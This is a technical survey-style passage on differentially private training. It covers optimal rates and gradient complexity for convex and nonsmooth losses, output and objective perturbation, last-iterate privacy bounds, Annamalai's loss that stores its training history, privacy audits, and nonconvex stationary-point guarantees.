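The privacy term is below 1/√n when d ln(1/δ) is less than nε². In the example, this holds when the model has fewer than about 4,300 parameters. Up to that size, privacy changes the rate by at most a constant factor.

### Rounding off the kinks

For losses with kinks, Bassily and colleagues replaced each record's loss f with its *Moreau envelope*,

f_β(θ) = min over v in W of f(v) + (β/2)‖θ − v‖².

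The envelope of |θ| is βθ²/2 for θ between −1/β and 1/β, and |θ| − 1/(2β) outside. In general, the envelope of an L-Lipschitz convex loss is convex, β-smooth and 2L-Lipschitz, and it lies below the original loss by at most L²/(2β). With β of order (L/M)√n, this gap is of order LM/√n, which is already a term in the optimal rate. When r exceeds 1/√n, the loss can be rounded more without changing the order of the rate. The optimal population rate therefore holds for all convex Lipschitz losses, including nonsmooth ones.

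Rounding can worsen the rate for empirical risk, as the previous section showed, but it does not worsen the rate for population risk, where an error of 1/√n is unavoidable.

Using the envelope takes a great deal of computation, because each of its gradients requires solving a small minimisation problem to high accuracy. Feldman, Koren and Talwar (2020), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, put the total at about n^4.5 gradients, which is more than 10²¹ for 50,000 records.

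### Linear time for smooth losses

Feldman and colleagues reached the optimal population rate with only n gradient computations, as many as non-private training needs. Their smoothness condition is the same as before up to a constant. One of their two algorithms works in phases, each with its own portion of the data:

1. Run ordinary gradient descent once over the portion, without noise.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the result.
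3. Start the next phase from there, with a smaller step size and less noise.

Swapping a record changes one step of its phase by at most 2ηL. Later steps are nonexpansive, so the phase's output also moves by at most 2ηL, and this bound determines how much noise to add. Each phase roughly halves the distance to a near-optimal model, so a logarithmic number of phases is enough. Each record belongs to a single phase, so privacy losses do not accumulate across phases.

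This algorithm's privacy guarantee itself depends on the lemma, as do the guarantees in several other proofs. If the loss has a kink, later steps can enlarge the difference between the outputs, and the noise may be too small to mask it.

The second algorithm makes one noisy pass over the data, with batches that grow towards the end, and publishes only the last model. Feldman and colleagues also reduced the privacy error for strongly convex losses from order √d/(nε) to order d/(nε)², in nearly linear time.

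Their method needs about n² gradients for losses with kinks. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Arora, Marinov and Ullah, 2020) achieves linear time for these losses, but only when ε is inversely proportional to n. With ε = 1/n and δ = 10⁻⁵, r is at least 3.4 even for a model with one parameter, so the bound is weaker than the trivial one.

### Gradient descent directly on losses with kinks

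Ordinary noisy gradient descent also works on losses with kinks if the steps are small enough. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, started from the third row of the table above. Kinks add at most 4η²L² to the squared gap in each step, and the differing record adds its own contribution. For full-batch steps, the gap after T steps is at most

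2ηL√T + 4ηLT/n.

For smooth losses, the bound has only a term like the second. The first term makes the bound uninformative at the usual settings, because with T = n and η = D/(L√n) it equals 2D, which is more than the diameter of the set.

They also proved that this term is unavoidable in high dimensions, using an example whose loss is close to the maximum of zero and the coordinates of θ. On one data set, training starts at the origin and stays there. On its neighbour, a single record pushes the parameters slightly off the origin, and each later step moves along a new coordinate axis. After T such steps, the two models are about η√T apart.

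The remedy is to take more, smaller steps. With L = D = 1, the optimisation error 1/(2ηT) is of order 1/√n only if ηT is at least of order √n. The stability term is of order 1/√n only if η√T is at most of order 1/√n. Dividing the first condition by the second shows that √T must be at least of order n, so T must be at least of order n². Noisy gradient descent achieves the optimal population rate with n² steps, each on one random record, and is much simpler than the phased algorithm.

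An unstable algorithm can still generalise well. Without privacy, a single pass of gradient descent over fresh records achieves the optimal population risk even on nonsmooth losses, although its stability bound is vacuous.

Some losses fall between the two cases. A gradient is *Hölder continuous* with exponent a if it changes by at most H·d^a when the parameters move a distance d. With a = 1 this is smoothness, and with a = 0 the gradient may jump. The loss |θ|^1.5 has a = ½. For such convex losses, the algebra behind the lemma limits the growth of the squared gap to order (ηH)^(2/(1−a)) per step. At a = ½, this is the fourth power of the step size, so n steps of size 1/√n add only about 1/n to the squared gap. The gap itself is then of order 1/√n, which is small enough to preserve the optimal rate. Puyu Wang, Yunwen Lei, Yiming Ying and Hai Zhang showed in 2021 that private gradient descent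 on these losses needs about n^((2−a)/(1+a)) steps to reach this rate when a is below ½. This number falls from n² at a = 0 to n at a = ½. Above ½, n steps are still enough, so the stability argument does not need full smoothness.

### How many gradients are necessary?

In 2020, Bassily and colleagues asked whether private training on losses with kinks must take quadratic time. Researchers soon found subquadratic algorithms. The table gives the number of gradients needed to reach the optimal population rate when d = n and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last two rows follow from the running times listed in Menart and Nikolov's *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles* (2025).

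| Loss | Algorithm | Gradients | For n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Bassily and colleagues, 2019 | n^1.5 | 11 million |
| Smooth | Feldman and colleagues, 2020 | n | 50,000 |
| With kinks | Bassily and colleagues, 2019 | n^4.5 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| With kinks | Bassily and colleagues, 2020 | n² | 2.5 billion |
| With kinks | Best of 2021 | n^(11/8) | 2.9 million |
| With kinks | Best of 2023 | n^(4/3) | 1.8 million |

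Menart and Nikolov also proved lower bounds on the number of gradients needed. These are the first such bounds to use the differential privacy requirement in the ordinary setting, where a trusted party holds the data. Earlier ones covered only the local model, in which each person's data must be privatised before anyone collects it. The new bounds are for empirical risk, but carry over to population risk up to logarithmic factors. Let α be the target excess risk, with L = D = 1.

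For smooth losses, every private algorithm needs at least about √d/α + min(1/α², n) gradients, ignoring logarithms. The first term comes from private averaging, where an algorithm that reads too few records cannot produce an average that is both accurate and private. A modified phased algorithm nearly matches the bound for α above 1/√n. The bound does not contain ε. A smaller ε raises the lowest achievable error, but reaching a given error above that level takes no more gradients.

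For losses with kinks, the lower bound covers only methods that receive gradients through private messages, as DP-SGD does. When d is at least of order 1/α², these methods need about √d/α² gradients, up to a cap of about d/log(1/α). The cap does not apply to methods that evaluate gradients at relatively few different points. Without privacy, 1/α² gradients are enough.

The loss in the proof contains about 1/α² hidden random directions, and an accurate model must have the right component along each of them. Learning one direction well enough takes about d bits of information. If a direction's gradient appears c times in a batch, a private message about the batch reveals at most about c² bits about that direction. Learning a direction therefore takes the fewest gradients when it appears √d times in the same batch. If batches hold at most m records, with m below √d, the total number of gradients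 needed rises to d/(mα²), so small batches make private training slower.

Up to a constant, the lowest error that privacy allows in the running example is α = 0.068. At that error and with a million parameters, these formulas give about 220 gradients without privacy. With privacy, they give about 15,000 for smooth losses and 220,000 for losses with kinks. DP-SGD matches the bound for losses with kinks when d is above roughly 1/α⁴.

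The bounds are further apart in lower dimensions. At d = n, the lower bound for losses with kinks is about n gradients, while the fastest algorithm that Menart and Nikolov list uses n^(4/3). The lower bound does not apply to that algorithm, because it is not limited to private messages.

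## Which privacy proofs themselves need convexity?

The standard privacy proof for DP-SGD adds up the privacy loss from every step and works for any loss function. Two other kinds of privacy proof depend on the loss function. Some methods add noise only once, either to the trained model or to the loss function before training, and their proofs must bound how far one record can move the minimum. Last-iterate analyses cover DP-SGD but assume that only the final model is published. They must bound how fast training can magnify a small difference between two models.

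### Adding noise to the trained model

*Output perturbation* finds the exact minimum of the loss without any noise and then adds noise to the result. The noise has to match the sensitivity of the minimiser, the furthest it can move when one record changes. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2011), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, bounded this distance for strongly convex losses. (The 2014 paper by Bassily, Smith and Thakurta has the same main title.)

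Let F be the average loss on n records, plus a regularising term such as (μ/2)‖θ‖² that makes it μ-strongly convex, and let θ₁ be its minimiser. Swapping one record adds some function h to F and moves the minimiser to θ₂. Each record has weight 1/n and a gradient of length at most L, so ∇h has length at most 2L/n. The gradient of F is zero at θ₁ and equals −∇h(θ₂) at θ₂. Strong convexity therefore gives

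μ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² ≤ ⟨∇F(θ₁) − ∇F(θ₂), θ₁ − θ₂⟩ = ⟨∇h(θ₂), θ₁ − θ₂⟩ ≤ (2L/n)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖,

and dividing by μ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ shows that the minimiser moves by at most 2L/(μn).

For the logistic loss with 50,000 records and μ = 0.01, this is 0.004. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian mechanism then needs a standard deviation of 0.039 per parameter. With a thousand parameters, the noise vector is about 1.2 long, more than the radius of the unit ball in the earlier examples. Chaudhuri and colleagues worked with pure differential privacy and drew noise whose density falls exponentially with its length. Its average length is 2d/(μnε), or 8 in this example.

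The argument does not require smoothness. Chaudhuri and colleagues assumed a differentiable loss, but *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) removed the differentiability conditions from the analysis of output perturbation for all convex Lipschitz losses on bounded sets.

### Adding noise to the loss

Objective perturbation draws a random vector b, adds ⟨b, θ⟩/n to the loss and publishes the minimiser θ̂ of the sum. Its privacy proof works backwards from the output. The gradient of the perturbed loss is zero at θ̂, so

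b = −n∇F(θ̂).

Anyone who knows the data and the output can solve for the noise. If F is strictly convex and differentiable, each b also leads to exactly one θ̂, and the change-of-variables formula gives the probability density of the output:

p(θ̂) = ν(−n∇F(θ̂)) · det(n∇²F(θ̂)),

where ν is the density of b and ∇²F is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. To prove privacy, we compare this density on two neighbouring data sets at the same θ̂.

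The swap changes n∇F(θ̂) by at most 2L, so the two values of b are at most 2L apart. If the noise density changes by a factor of at most e^ε over that distance, the ratio of the ν terms is at most e^ε.

The determinants also differ. On either data set, n∇²F is the sum of a common matrix, whose eigenvalues are all at least nμ, and the Hessian of the one record that differs. In a linear model such as logistic regression, that record's Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue, which is at most β. Adding this Hessian to the common matrix multiplies the determinant by between 1 and 1 + β/(nμ), so the ratio of the two determinants is at most 1 + β/(nμ). In the logistic example this factor is 1.0005, which adds 0.0005 to ε. Chaudhuri and colleagues' bound was the square of this factor. In *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026), Watkins and Arora removed the square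 by comparing both Hessians with the common matrix.

This proof requires smoothness as well as convexity, and it fails when the loss has a kink. Suppose there is one parameter θ, and one record contributes |θ| to the total loss while the others contribute smooth convex functions. Then every b in an interval of length 2 gives exactly θ̂ = 0. If we replace that record with one that contributes |θ − 0.1|, only one value of b gives θ̂ = 0. An output of exactly 0 therefore has positive probability on the first data set and zero probability on the second, so seeing it reveals which record was used.

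### A loss with two wells

Both methods fail on some nonconvex losses, however many records there are. Take one parameter θ between −2 and 2, and give each record the loss

ℓ(θ; x) = (θ² − 1)² − x·v(θ).

The first term has two equally deep wells, at −1 and +1. The function v rises smoothly from −1 to 1 as θ goes from −½ to ½ and is flat elsewhere, so a record with x = 1 makes the right well slightly deeper and a record with x = −1 does the same to the left one. Suppose 25,001 records have x = 1 and 25,000 have x = −1. The global minimum is then at +1, but changing one record from x = 1 to x = −1 moves it to −1.

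The sensitivity of the minimiser is therefore 2. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, output perturbation needs noise with a standard deviation of 19, nearly five times the width of the permitted interval. The two wells differ in average loss by only 0.00004, so choosing one by tossing a coin would be private and accurate. Output perturbation does badly because it first finds the exact minimum.

Objective perturbation hides which well was deeper, but the position of θ̂ inside the well can still reveal it. On the original data, θ̂ is in the right well when b is below about 1, and its value is then about 1 − b/(8n). After the swap, θ̂ is in the right well only when b is below about −1. Values of b between −1 and 1 therefore put θ̂ within 1/(8n) of +1 on the original data, but no value of b puts it there after the swap. If b is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 40, this happens in 2% of runs, so the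 method is not private for any ε unless δ is at least 0.02. Reducing that probability to 10⁻⁵ would require a standard deviation of about 80,000, and the random term would then typically change the average loss by more than the height of the barrier between the wells.

In *Oracle Efficient Private Non-Convex Optimization*, Neel, Roth and colleagues (2019) proved that objective perturbation can be private without convexity, but only with θ restricted to a finite set of candidates, each at least τ from every other. Suppose that some noise vector makes candidate w the minimiser of the perturbed objective on one data set. The proof has to find a nearby noise vector that makes w the minimiser on the neighbouring data set too. Shifting the noise towards w favours w, but it may favour a candidate further out in the same direction even more. The paper avoids this by mapping all the candidates onto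 a unit sphere with one extra dimension, where a shift towards w favours w more than any other candidate.

Their algorithm is private and accurate for any Lipschitz loss on such a set, but the noise grows as 1/τ, and the proof assumes that a solver finds the exact global minimum of the perturbed loss. This is realistic for small problems, because integer-programming solvers can certify that they have found the minimum. On the Adult data set of census records, Neel and colleagues privately minimised the number of classification errors of a linear model, a nonconvex problem, and got better results than with private logistic regression. No solver can certify a global minimum for a neural network of practical size. Neel and colleagues also gave an algorithm for continuous parameters. Its privacy proof needs only a bounded Lipschitz loss, but its accuracy proof uses convexity.

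### Stopping before the exact minimum

Requiring the exact minimum is a problem for convex losses too, because optimisers stop before they reach it. The usual remedy is to add a little more noise at the end. Bassily and colleagues used this remedy in 2019 to reach the optimal population risk for convex, smooth losses with about n log n gradient evaluations.

Watkins and Arora proved that the extra noise is unnecessary for some losses. Their method perturbs the loss with a noise vector z, runs N steps of gradient descent from a fixed starting point, and publishes the resulting parameters. The gradient of the perturbed loss is not zero at those parameters, so the formula for recovering the noise no longer holds exactly. But they showed that after enough steps, the map from z to the output is still one-to-one on a region that contains z with high probability. The change-of-variables argument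 therefore still works, with an error that shrinks geometrically in N.

In their example, a logistic regression with a million records, 10,000 parameters and μ = 0.01, the theorem applies from 1,319 steps and gives ε = 1 with δ below 10⁻⁷. A sharper version of the theorem needs 519 steps. The starting point must not depend on z. They give a linear loss for which starting at a multiple of z cancels all the noise in the published model.

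Their privacy theorem assumes a strongly convex, smooth loss with a Lipschitz Hessian, and a generalised linear model, in which each record's loss depends on θ only through ⟨θ, x⟩. Strong convexity makes the influence of gradient descent's starting point fade, and the Lipschitz Hessian keeps the curvature along the path close to the curvature at its end.

*Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (Cortild and Cartis, 2026) drops the assumption of bounded gradients. It adds a random quadratic function to the loss, so the noise itself makes the objective strongly convex. The records' gradients then need to be within a known distance of each other at only one public point. In linear regression, for example, the squared loss ½(⟨θ, x⟩ − y)² has gradients that grow without limit as θ grows, but at θ = 0 the gradient is −yx, which is bounded if x and y are. The loss must still be convex, smooth and twice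 differentiable, and each record's Hessian must have low rank for the noise to be small.

### Publishing only the final model

In practice people usually publish only DP-SGD's last model, but composition charges for all of them.

Suppose each step of full-batch training moves θ along the average clipped gradient, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every parameter, and projects the result onto a convex set of diameter D. Swapping one record changes a step by at most g = 2ηC/n. Composition gives a total privacy loss of ρ = Tg²/(2s²) after T steps, which grows without limit as T increases.

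The privacy loss also has a crude upper limit. Before the last step, the models from two neighbouring data sets are at most D apart, and the last step's noise masks a gap of that size with a privacy loss of roughly D²/(2s²). This limit holds for any loss function but is usually far too large to be useful. The aim of a last-iterate analysis is to prove a bound smaller than both figures.

The main tool is the *Rényi divergence* of order κ > 1, which measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

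D_κ(P‖Q) = (1/(κ − 1)) · ln E[(P/Q)^κ], with the expectation taken over Q.

For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation s and means a distance Δ apart, the Rényi divergence of order κ equals κΔ²/(2s²), which is κ times the ρ of the composition proof. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov, Talwar and Thakurta, 2018) introduced a *shifted* version, D_κ^(z)(P‖Q), which is the smallest divergence from Q that we can reach after moving each point of P by up to z. It is zero if we can turn P into Q by moving each point by at most z.

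Two lemmas describe how the shifted divergence changes during a training step:

- **Noise.** Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to both distributions. For any h ≥ 0, the divergence with shift z afterwards is at most the divergence with shift z + h before, plus κh²/(2s²). The noise lets us cover a further distance h for a price of κh²/(2s²).
- **Gradient steps.** Suppose we apply the same map to both distributions, and the map stretches distances by a factor of at most c. The divergence with shift cz afterwards is at most the divergence with shift z before. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, include a short proof. Take the best way of moving the points of P by up to z and apply the map to the result. The moved points are now within cz of where they would otherwise have been, and applying the same map to two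 distributions never increases their divergence.

For a convex, smooth loss and a small enough step, gradient steps are nonexpansive, so c = 1. Suppose a record affects only one step and moves the model by a distance g. Composition bounds the record's privacy loss by g²/(2s²). The analysis can instead split the distance equally across the noise of that step and the next k − 1 steps, so each covers g/k. The bound is then k·(g/k)²/(2s²) = g²/(2ks²), which is k times smaller, or 1% of the composition bound after a hundred steps.

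Feldman and colleagues used this for a single pass over the data. The record used in the last step gains no extra privacy. One version therefore stops at a random time, so that no record is certain to come last. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) and *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) extended the idea to many passes.

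With full batches, every record affects every step, so the noise has two jobs. Over the last k steps, part of it masks the record's continuing influence, and the rest masks the gap of at most D that built up earlier. Dividing the noise optimally gives

ρ = (g√k + D/√k)²/(2s²),

which is lowest at k = D/g, where it equals 2gD/s². T does not appear. Composition gives the better bound for the first 4D/g steps, and after this burn-in period further training costs no more privacy. Altschuler and Talwar proved the levelling-off for convex, smooth, Lipschitz losses on bounded sets, also with random batches. They constructed a worst case whose privacy loss matches their bound up to a constant.

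Ye and Shokri assumed strong convexity and did not need a bounded set. Their bound converges exponentially fast because strong convexity pulls the two models together at every step. Treating each batch as a small data set gives a bound that levels off far above the composition bound, because it ignores the steps that do not use the record. Ye and Shokri's analysis includes those steps, which lowers the bound by a factor of about n/b for records in the first batch, where b is the batch size.

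The saving matters for long training with fairly large steps. With the step size from the accuracy proof for convex losses, the burn-in lasts at least 2n√T steps, so training would need more than 4n² steps to get past it. For the logistic example with a thousand parameters and 50,000 records, that is 10 billion steps, whereas the accuracy proof requires only about 220,000. Publishing only the last model therefore does not improve the optimal rate, as the lower bounds imply.

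### Last-iterate bounds without convexity

If the loss is smooth but not convex, a gradient step can stretch distances by a factor of c = 1 + ηβ. Clipping the gradients does not increase this factor, because capping two vectors at the same maximum length never moves them further apart. Chien and Li showed that the privacy loss still levels off on a bounded set.

What changes is the value of later noise. A gap grows by a factor of c at each step, so noise added j steps later has to cover a distance c^j times as large. Spreading the work over more steps soon stops helping. Even with unlimited steps, the price of masking an earlier gap of D cannot fall below

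D²(c² − 1)/(2s²).

This is zero when c = 1, which is why the convex bound can be so small. The table applies Chien and Li's formula to a set of diameter D = 2 with g = 0.002.

| Loss | Step factor c | Final ρ, in units of 1/(2s²) | Steps before composition exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex and smooth | 1 | 0.016 | 4,000 |
| Smooth, ηβ = 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.096 | 24,000 |
| Smooth, ηβ = 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.86 | 214,000 |
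| Any loss, using only the last step's noise | none | 4 | 1,000,000 |

With ηβ = 0.01, the final privacy loss and the burn-in are both about six times as large without convexity. Once ηβ is above about 0.41, c² − 1 exceeds 1 and the analysis does no better than the crude limit in the last row. Chien and Li acknowledge that the constants for a neural network are large when the analysis treats all its weights as one vector, and they suggest bounding the constants layer by layer.

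They also weakened the smoothness condition, requiring only that the gradient be Hölder continuous with a constant H and any exponent a above zero. A step then stretches a gap z to at most z + ηHz^a, so small gaps can grow very quickly. With ηH = 0.1 and a = ½, a gap of 0.0001 can grow to 0.0011 in one step. As a approaches zero, the condition limits only the size of the gradient's change, which clipping already does, and the privacy bound falls back to the better of composition and the crude limit.

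Chien and Li trained a two-layer network with 64 hidden units on the Iris data set and estimated H for several exponents by sampling pairs of points near the training path. The resulting bounds levelled off, and some exponents below 1 gave better bounds than full smoothness did. Because sampling can underestimate H, these results do not prove a privacy guarantee for the network, and Chien and Li present them as a proof of concept. A ReLU network's gradient jumps, so the network does not satisfy the condition for any exponent above zero.

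*Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge Even for Non-Convex Losses* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. On a bounded set, Gaussian noise with standard deviation s makes the output distributions overlap even when two models start as far apart as possible. Every noisy step therefore shrinks the difference between the two runs, regardless of the gradient. When the set is about 2s across, the overlap is large and the difference shrinks by around a third per step. When the set is hundreds of times wider than s, as is common in training, the overlap is negligible and the difference barely shrinks. Chien and Li point out that the bound depends heavily on random batches, and that with full batches it reduces to the crude limit.

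*Privacy of the Last Iterate in Cyclically-Sampled DP-SGD on Nonconvex Composite Losses* (Kong and Ribero, 2024) assumes a limit on how far the loss departs from convexity. Chien and Li, whose work competes with this paper, say its privacy bound is always above the crude limit and does not approach zero as the number of records grows, even though each record then has less influence. Both points follow from the form of the bound, (c₁D + c₂)²/(2s²) with c₁ above 1. Kong and Ribero also showed that a clipped gradient step has a finite stretching factor even if the loss is not Lipschitz.

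Work published in 2025 extended last-iterate analysis to gradients with a general modulus of continuity (any fixed limit on how much the gradient can change over a given distance) and to zeroth-order methods, which estimate gradients from values of the loss. It also gave further results for smooth losses on bounded sets.

### A loss that stores the training history

Annamalai proved in 2024 that no last-iterate analysis can improve on composition for every loss. The proof constructs a loss for which the final model contains everything an attacker could have learned from the intermediate ones.

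The model has a single parameter θ, which starts at zero. One data set contains only zeros, and its neighbour has one extra record with the value 1. An attacker who saw every step would get a noisy number from each, centred on 1 if the extra record was in that step's batch and on 0 otherwise. The best test scores each number v by the logarithm of how much likelier v is if the extra record is in the data, then adds up the scores.

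The loss makes DP-SGD carry out this test on itself. It uses the large digits of θ as storage and the small ones for the latest noisy number. Suppose that θ = 1200.7, with sampling probability q = 0.1 and noise multiplier σ = 1:

1. Rounding θ to the nearest ten gives 1200, the stored total, which stands for a score of 1.2. The remainder, 0.7, is the latest noisy number.
2. The score of 0.7 is 0.022. The loss rounds it up to 0.03 and multiplies it by 1,000, which gives 30.
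3. The gradients of the batch add up to 30 − 0.7, plus 1 if the extra record is present. The update erases the 0.7 and leaves 1230 plus a fresh noisy number.

Clipping does not prevent this because the update is divided among all the records in the batch, so each one contributes only a tiny gradient. The construction needs a very large data set, and Annamalai used 10 billion zeros. The noise rarely reaches the tens digit, so it rarely corrupts the stored total. When training ends, the attacker reads the total score from the final model.

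Annamalai also checked the construction with an *audit*, an experiment that measures leakage by attacking trained models. Annamalai ran DP-SGD 5,000 times on each of the two data sets, recorded how often the attacker mistook each data set for the other, and calculated ε from those error rates. The audit covered theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10 in two settings: q = 0.1 with T = 100 steps, and q = 0.01 with T = 1,024 steps. Averaged over five repetitions, the measured ε matched the theoretical ε within the error bars in every case.

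With a linear loss, by contrast, the gradient does not depend on θ, so the final model is the sum of all the noisy steps. If the extra record took part in K of the T steps, it shifted the sum by K units of the clipping threshold, and the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√T. With q = 0.01, T = 1,024 and σ = 0.5, the shift is about 10 and the noise about 16. Someone who saw every step would look for shifts of 1 in noise with standard deviation 0.5. Hiding the intermediate models therefore improves privacy a great deal with a linear loss, but Annamalai's loss removes that benefit.

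With full batches, publishing only the last model gives no privacy benefit for the linear loss. The shift is T and the noise has standard deviation σ√T, so ρ = T²/(2Tσ²) = T/(2σ²), which is the composition bound. Convexity and smoothness alone therefore do not guarantee a benefit with full batches. The last-iterate theorems for this setting also assume strong convexity or a bounded parameter set.

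### Why these results are compatible

Annamalai's loss function violates assumptions of the theorems that show the privacy loss levelling off. Its rounding step makes the gradient jump whenever θ passes the midpoint between two multiples of ten, and θ has no upper limit.

| Result | Convexity | Gradient | Parameter set | Privacy loss of the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Not needed | Clipped | Any | Bound grows with T |
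| Ye and Shokri | Strong | Smooth loss | Any | Levels off |
| Altschuler and Talwar | Needed | Smooth loss | Bounded | Levels off |
| Chien and Li | Not needed | Clipped, Hölder continuous | Bounded | Levels off, later and higher |
| Asoodeh and Diaz | Not needed | Clipped | Bounded | Levels off, often near the crude limit |
| Annamalai's loss | Absent | Clipped, with jumps | Unbounded | Equals the composition bound |

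Bounding the parameters would do little to limit the privacy loss. A set 10,000 wide has room for the scores of a long training run, and with s = 1 the crude limit is then ρ = 50 million. The loss eventually levels off, but at a value that offers no protection. Smoothing the gradient without limiting how fast it changes would not help either. Replacing a jump of 10 with a slope over a distance of 0.1 gives a step factor of about 100, and at that factor Chien and Li's bound is worse than the crude limit. Without convexity, these theorems give a useful guarantee only if the set is bounded and the gradient changes slowly compared with the step size.

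### What audits of ordinary networks show

Annamalai's loss is artificial, and there is no reason to expect a network trained on photographs to keep a record of its own training. Audits can measure how much ordinary networks leak, but they give only a lower bound on ε. If that bound is below the ε guaranteed by the proof, either the guarantee is loose or a better attack exists.

According to Annamalai, earlier audits of final models all fell short of the theoretical ε. Jayaraman and Evans found a large gap in 2019. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea narrowed it in 2020 by planting specially chosen records in the data and starting every run from the same parameters. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues used worst-case data sets to match the theoretical ε for an attacker who sees every step, but not for one who sees only the final model. By 2023 they had matched it on ordinary data sets too, again only for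 an attacker who sees every step.

Two 2024 audits came close to the limit using only the final model, in training without random batches. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, assumes an attacker who chooses the gradients of the differing record. Annamalai and De Cristofaro separately obtained a similar result. The calculation for the linear loss suggests that this is because, with full batches, the final model can leak as much as the whole sequence of models, even with a loss this simple. In that setting, a new privacy theorem can improve little on existing ones unless it assumes strong convexity, which neural networks lack, or a bounded parameter set.

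With random batches, the audits of ordinary losses still fell short of the proven privacy bound. A sharper theorem may be possible in this setting, but it would have to rely on a property that ordinary networks have and Annamalai's loss lacks. Annamalai left open whether ReLU networks trained with the usual classification loss have such a property.

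## What can be guaranteed when the lowest loss cannot be found?

With a convex loss, noisy gradient descent comes close to the lowest loss that any permitted model attains. Finding even an approximate minimum of a general nonconvex loss is NP-hard, with or without privacy, which means that nobody knows a fast algorithm for it and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Given unlimited computing time, a private algorithm can still come close to the lowest loss, at least for small models. The more modest target for efficient algorithms is a point where the gradient is small.

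### Close to the lowest loss, in exponential time

The optimal pure-privacy method for convex losses, which draws θ at random but strongly favours low losses, is called the *exponential mechanism*. Bassily and colleagues observed in 2014 that it also works for any Lipschitz loss on a bounded set if it draws from a finite *net* of candidates, spaced so that no point of the set is far from one. Lowy, Ullman and Wright (2024), in *How to Make the Gradients Small Privately*, use this version for nonconvex losses:

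1. Choose candidates so that every permitted θ is within Dd/(nε) of one of them, where D is the diameter of the set. When d is below nε, about (2nε/d)^d candidates are enough.
2. Give each candidate θ the weight exp(−nεF(θ)/(4LD)), where F is the average loss on the n records.
3. Draw one candidate with probability proportional to its weight, and publish it.

Privacy follows from the Lipschitz condition. One record's loss varies by at most LD over the set, so swapping a record changes the difference in F between any two candidates by at most 2LD/n. Dividing every weight by the weight of one fixed candidate leaves the probabilities unchanged. After this division, swapping a record changes each weight, and the sum of the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, and δ is zero.

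For accuracy, consider the candidates whose loss exceeds the best candidate's by more than t. Each has at most exp(−nεt/(4LD)) times the best candidate's weight. Even if all (2nε/d)^d candidates were this bad, their total probability would be small once t is somewhat above

4LD · (d/(nε)) · ln(2nε/d).

The best candidate is itself within LD·d/(nε) of the lowest loss, so the excess empirical risk is of order LD·d/(nε), up to a logarithmic factor. The argument does not use convexity or smoothness. It covers the two-well loss from the previous section because the mechanism chooses each well with nearly equal probability.

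The mechanism takes too long to run. With n = 50,000, ε = 1 and a thousand parameters, the net has about 10²⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and the mechanism has to evaluate the loss at every one. If the loss is convex, one can draw from nearly the same distribution in polynomial time without constructing a net. Convexity also removes the logarithm, because a convex function never gets less steep as one moves away from its minimum, which limits how many bad candidates there can be.

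Privacy also increases the excess loss more without convexity. For convex losses with δ above zero, the optimal rate is of order √d/(nε), and the exponential mechanism's rate is √d times larger. Lowy and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Arun Ganesh and others that the mechanism is optimal for nonconvex Lipschitz losses, so a better algorithm could not remove this factor in the worst case. In the example with a thousand parameters and L = D = 1, the bound above is 0.39. Once d exceeds nε, the rate is above the trivial bound LD, so even unlimited computing time doesn't help. Computation is therefore the main obstacle for models with far fewer parameters than nε. For larger networks, privacy also prevents any guarantee of a near-lowest loss in the worst case.

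### The descent inequality

An *α-stationary point* is a parameter vector at which the gradient has length at most α. Gradient descent can find such points efficiently even when the loss is not convex, and the proof needs smoothness instead. A β-smooth function satisfies

F(θ′) ≤ F(θ) + ⟨∇F(θ), θ′ − θ⟩ + (β/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

A convex function never falls below its tangents. Smoothness limits how far a function can rise above its tangents, but does not determine where the minimum is.

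Apply it to a full-batch noisy step, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(∇F(θₜ) + zₜ), where the noise zₜ has standard deviation s in each of the d coordinates and θ may take any value. After averaging over the noise, for any step size η up to 1/β,

E[F(θₜ₊₁)] ≤ E[F(θₜ)] − (η/2) · E‖∇F(θₜ)‖² + βη²ds²/2.

The middle term is the progress made by following the gradient, and the last is the average harm done by the noise. The convex proof tracked the distance to the best model θ*, and needed convexity to ensure that following the gradient led towards it. The new proof tracks the loss itself, and instead needs smoothness to ensure that random movement raises the loss only by an amount proportional to η². On a loss with kinks, that increase could be proportional to η, as the progress is, so smaller steps would not reduce the harm relative to the progress.

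Let B be the amount by which the starting loss exceeds the lowest loss. Adding up the inequalities over T steps cancels all the intermediate losses, and the total decrease cannot exceed B, so

(1/T) Σ E‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2B/(ηT) + βηds².

The privacy accounting is the same as for convex losses, where the total squared length of the noise in one step, ds², came to 8L²Tr² with r = √(d ln(1/δ))/(nε). The bound becomes

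2B/(ηT) + 8βL²r² · ηT.

Only the product ηT matters, which is roughly the total distance that training could cover per unit of gradient. The model hardly moves if ηT is too small, and the noise dominates if it is too large. The best value is √B/(2Lr√β), which gives a bound of 8Lr√(βB).

This bounds the average squared gradient over the path, so the same bound holds for the expected squared gradient of a model chosen at random from the path. The length of its gradient is therefore of order r^(1/2). Averaging the parameter vectors, as in the convex proof, would not work. For the loss (θ² − 1)², if two thirds of the models on the path are at the minimum +1 and one third are at the minimum −1, every gradient is zero, but the average is θ = 1/3, where the gradient has length 1.19.

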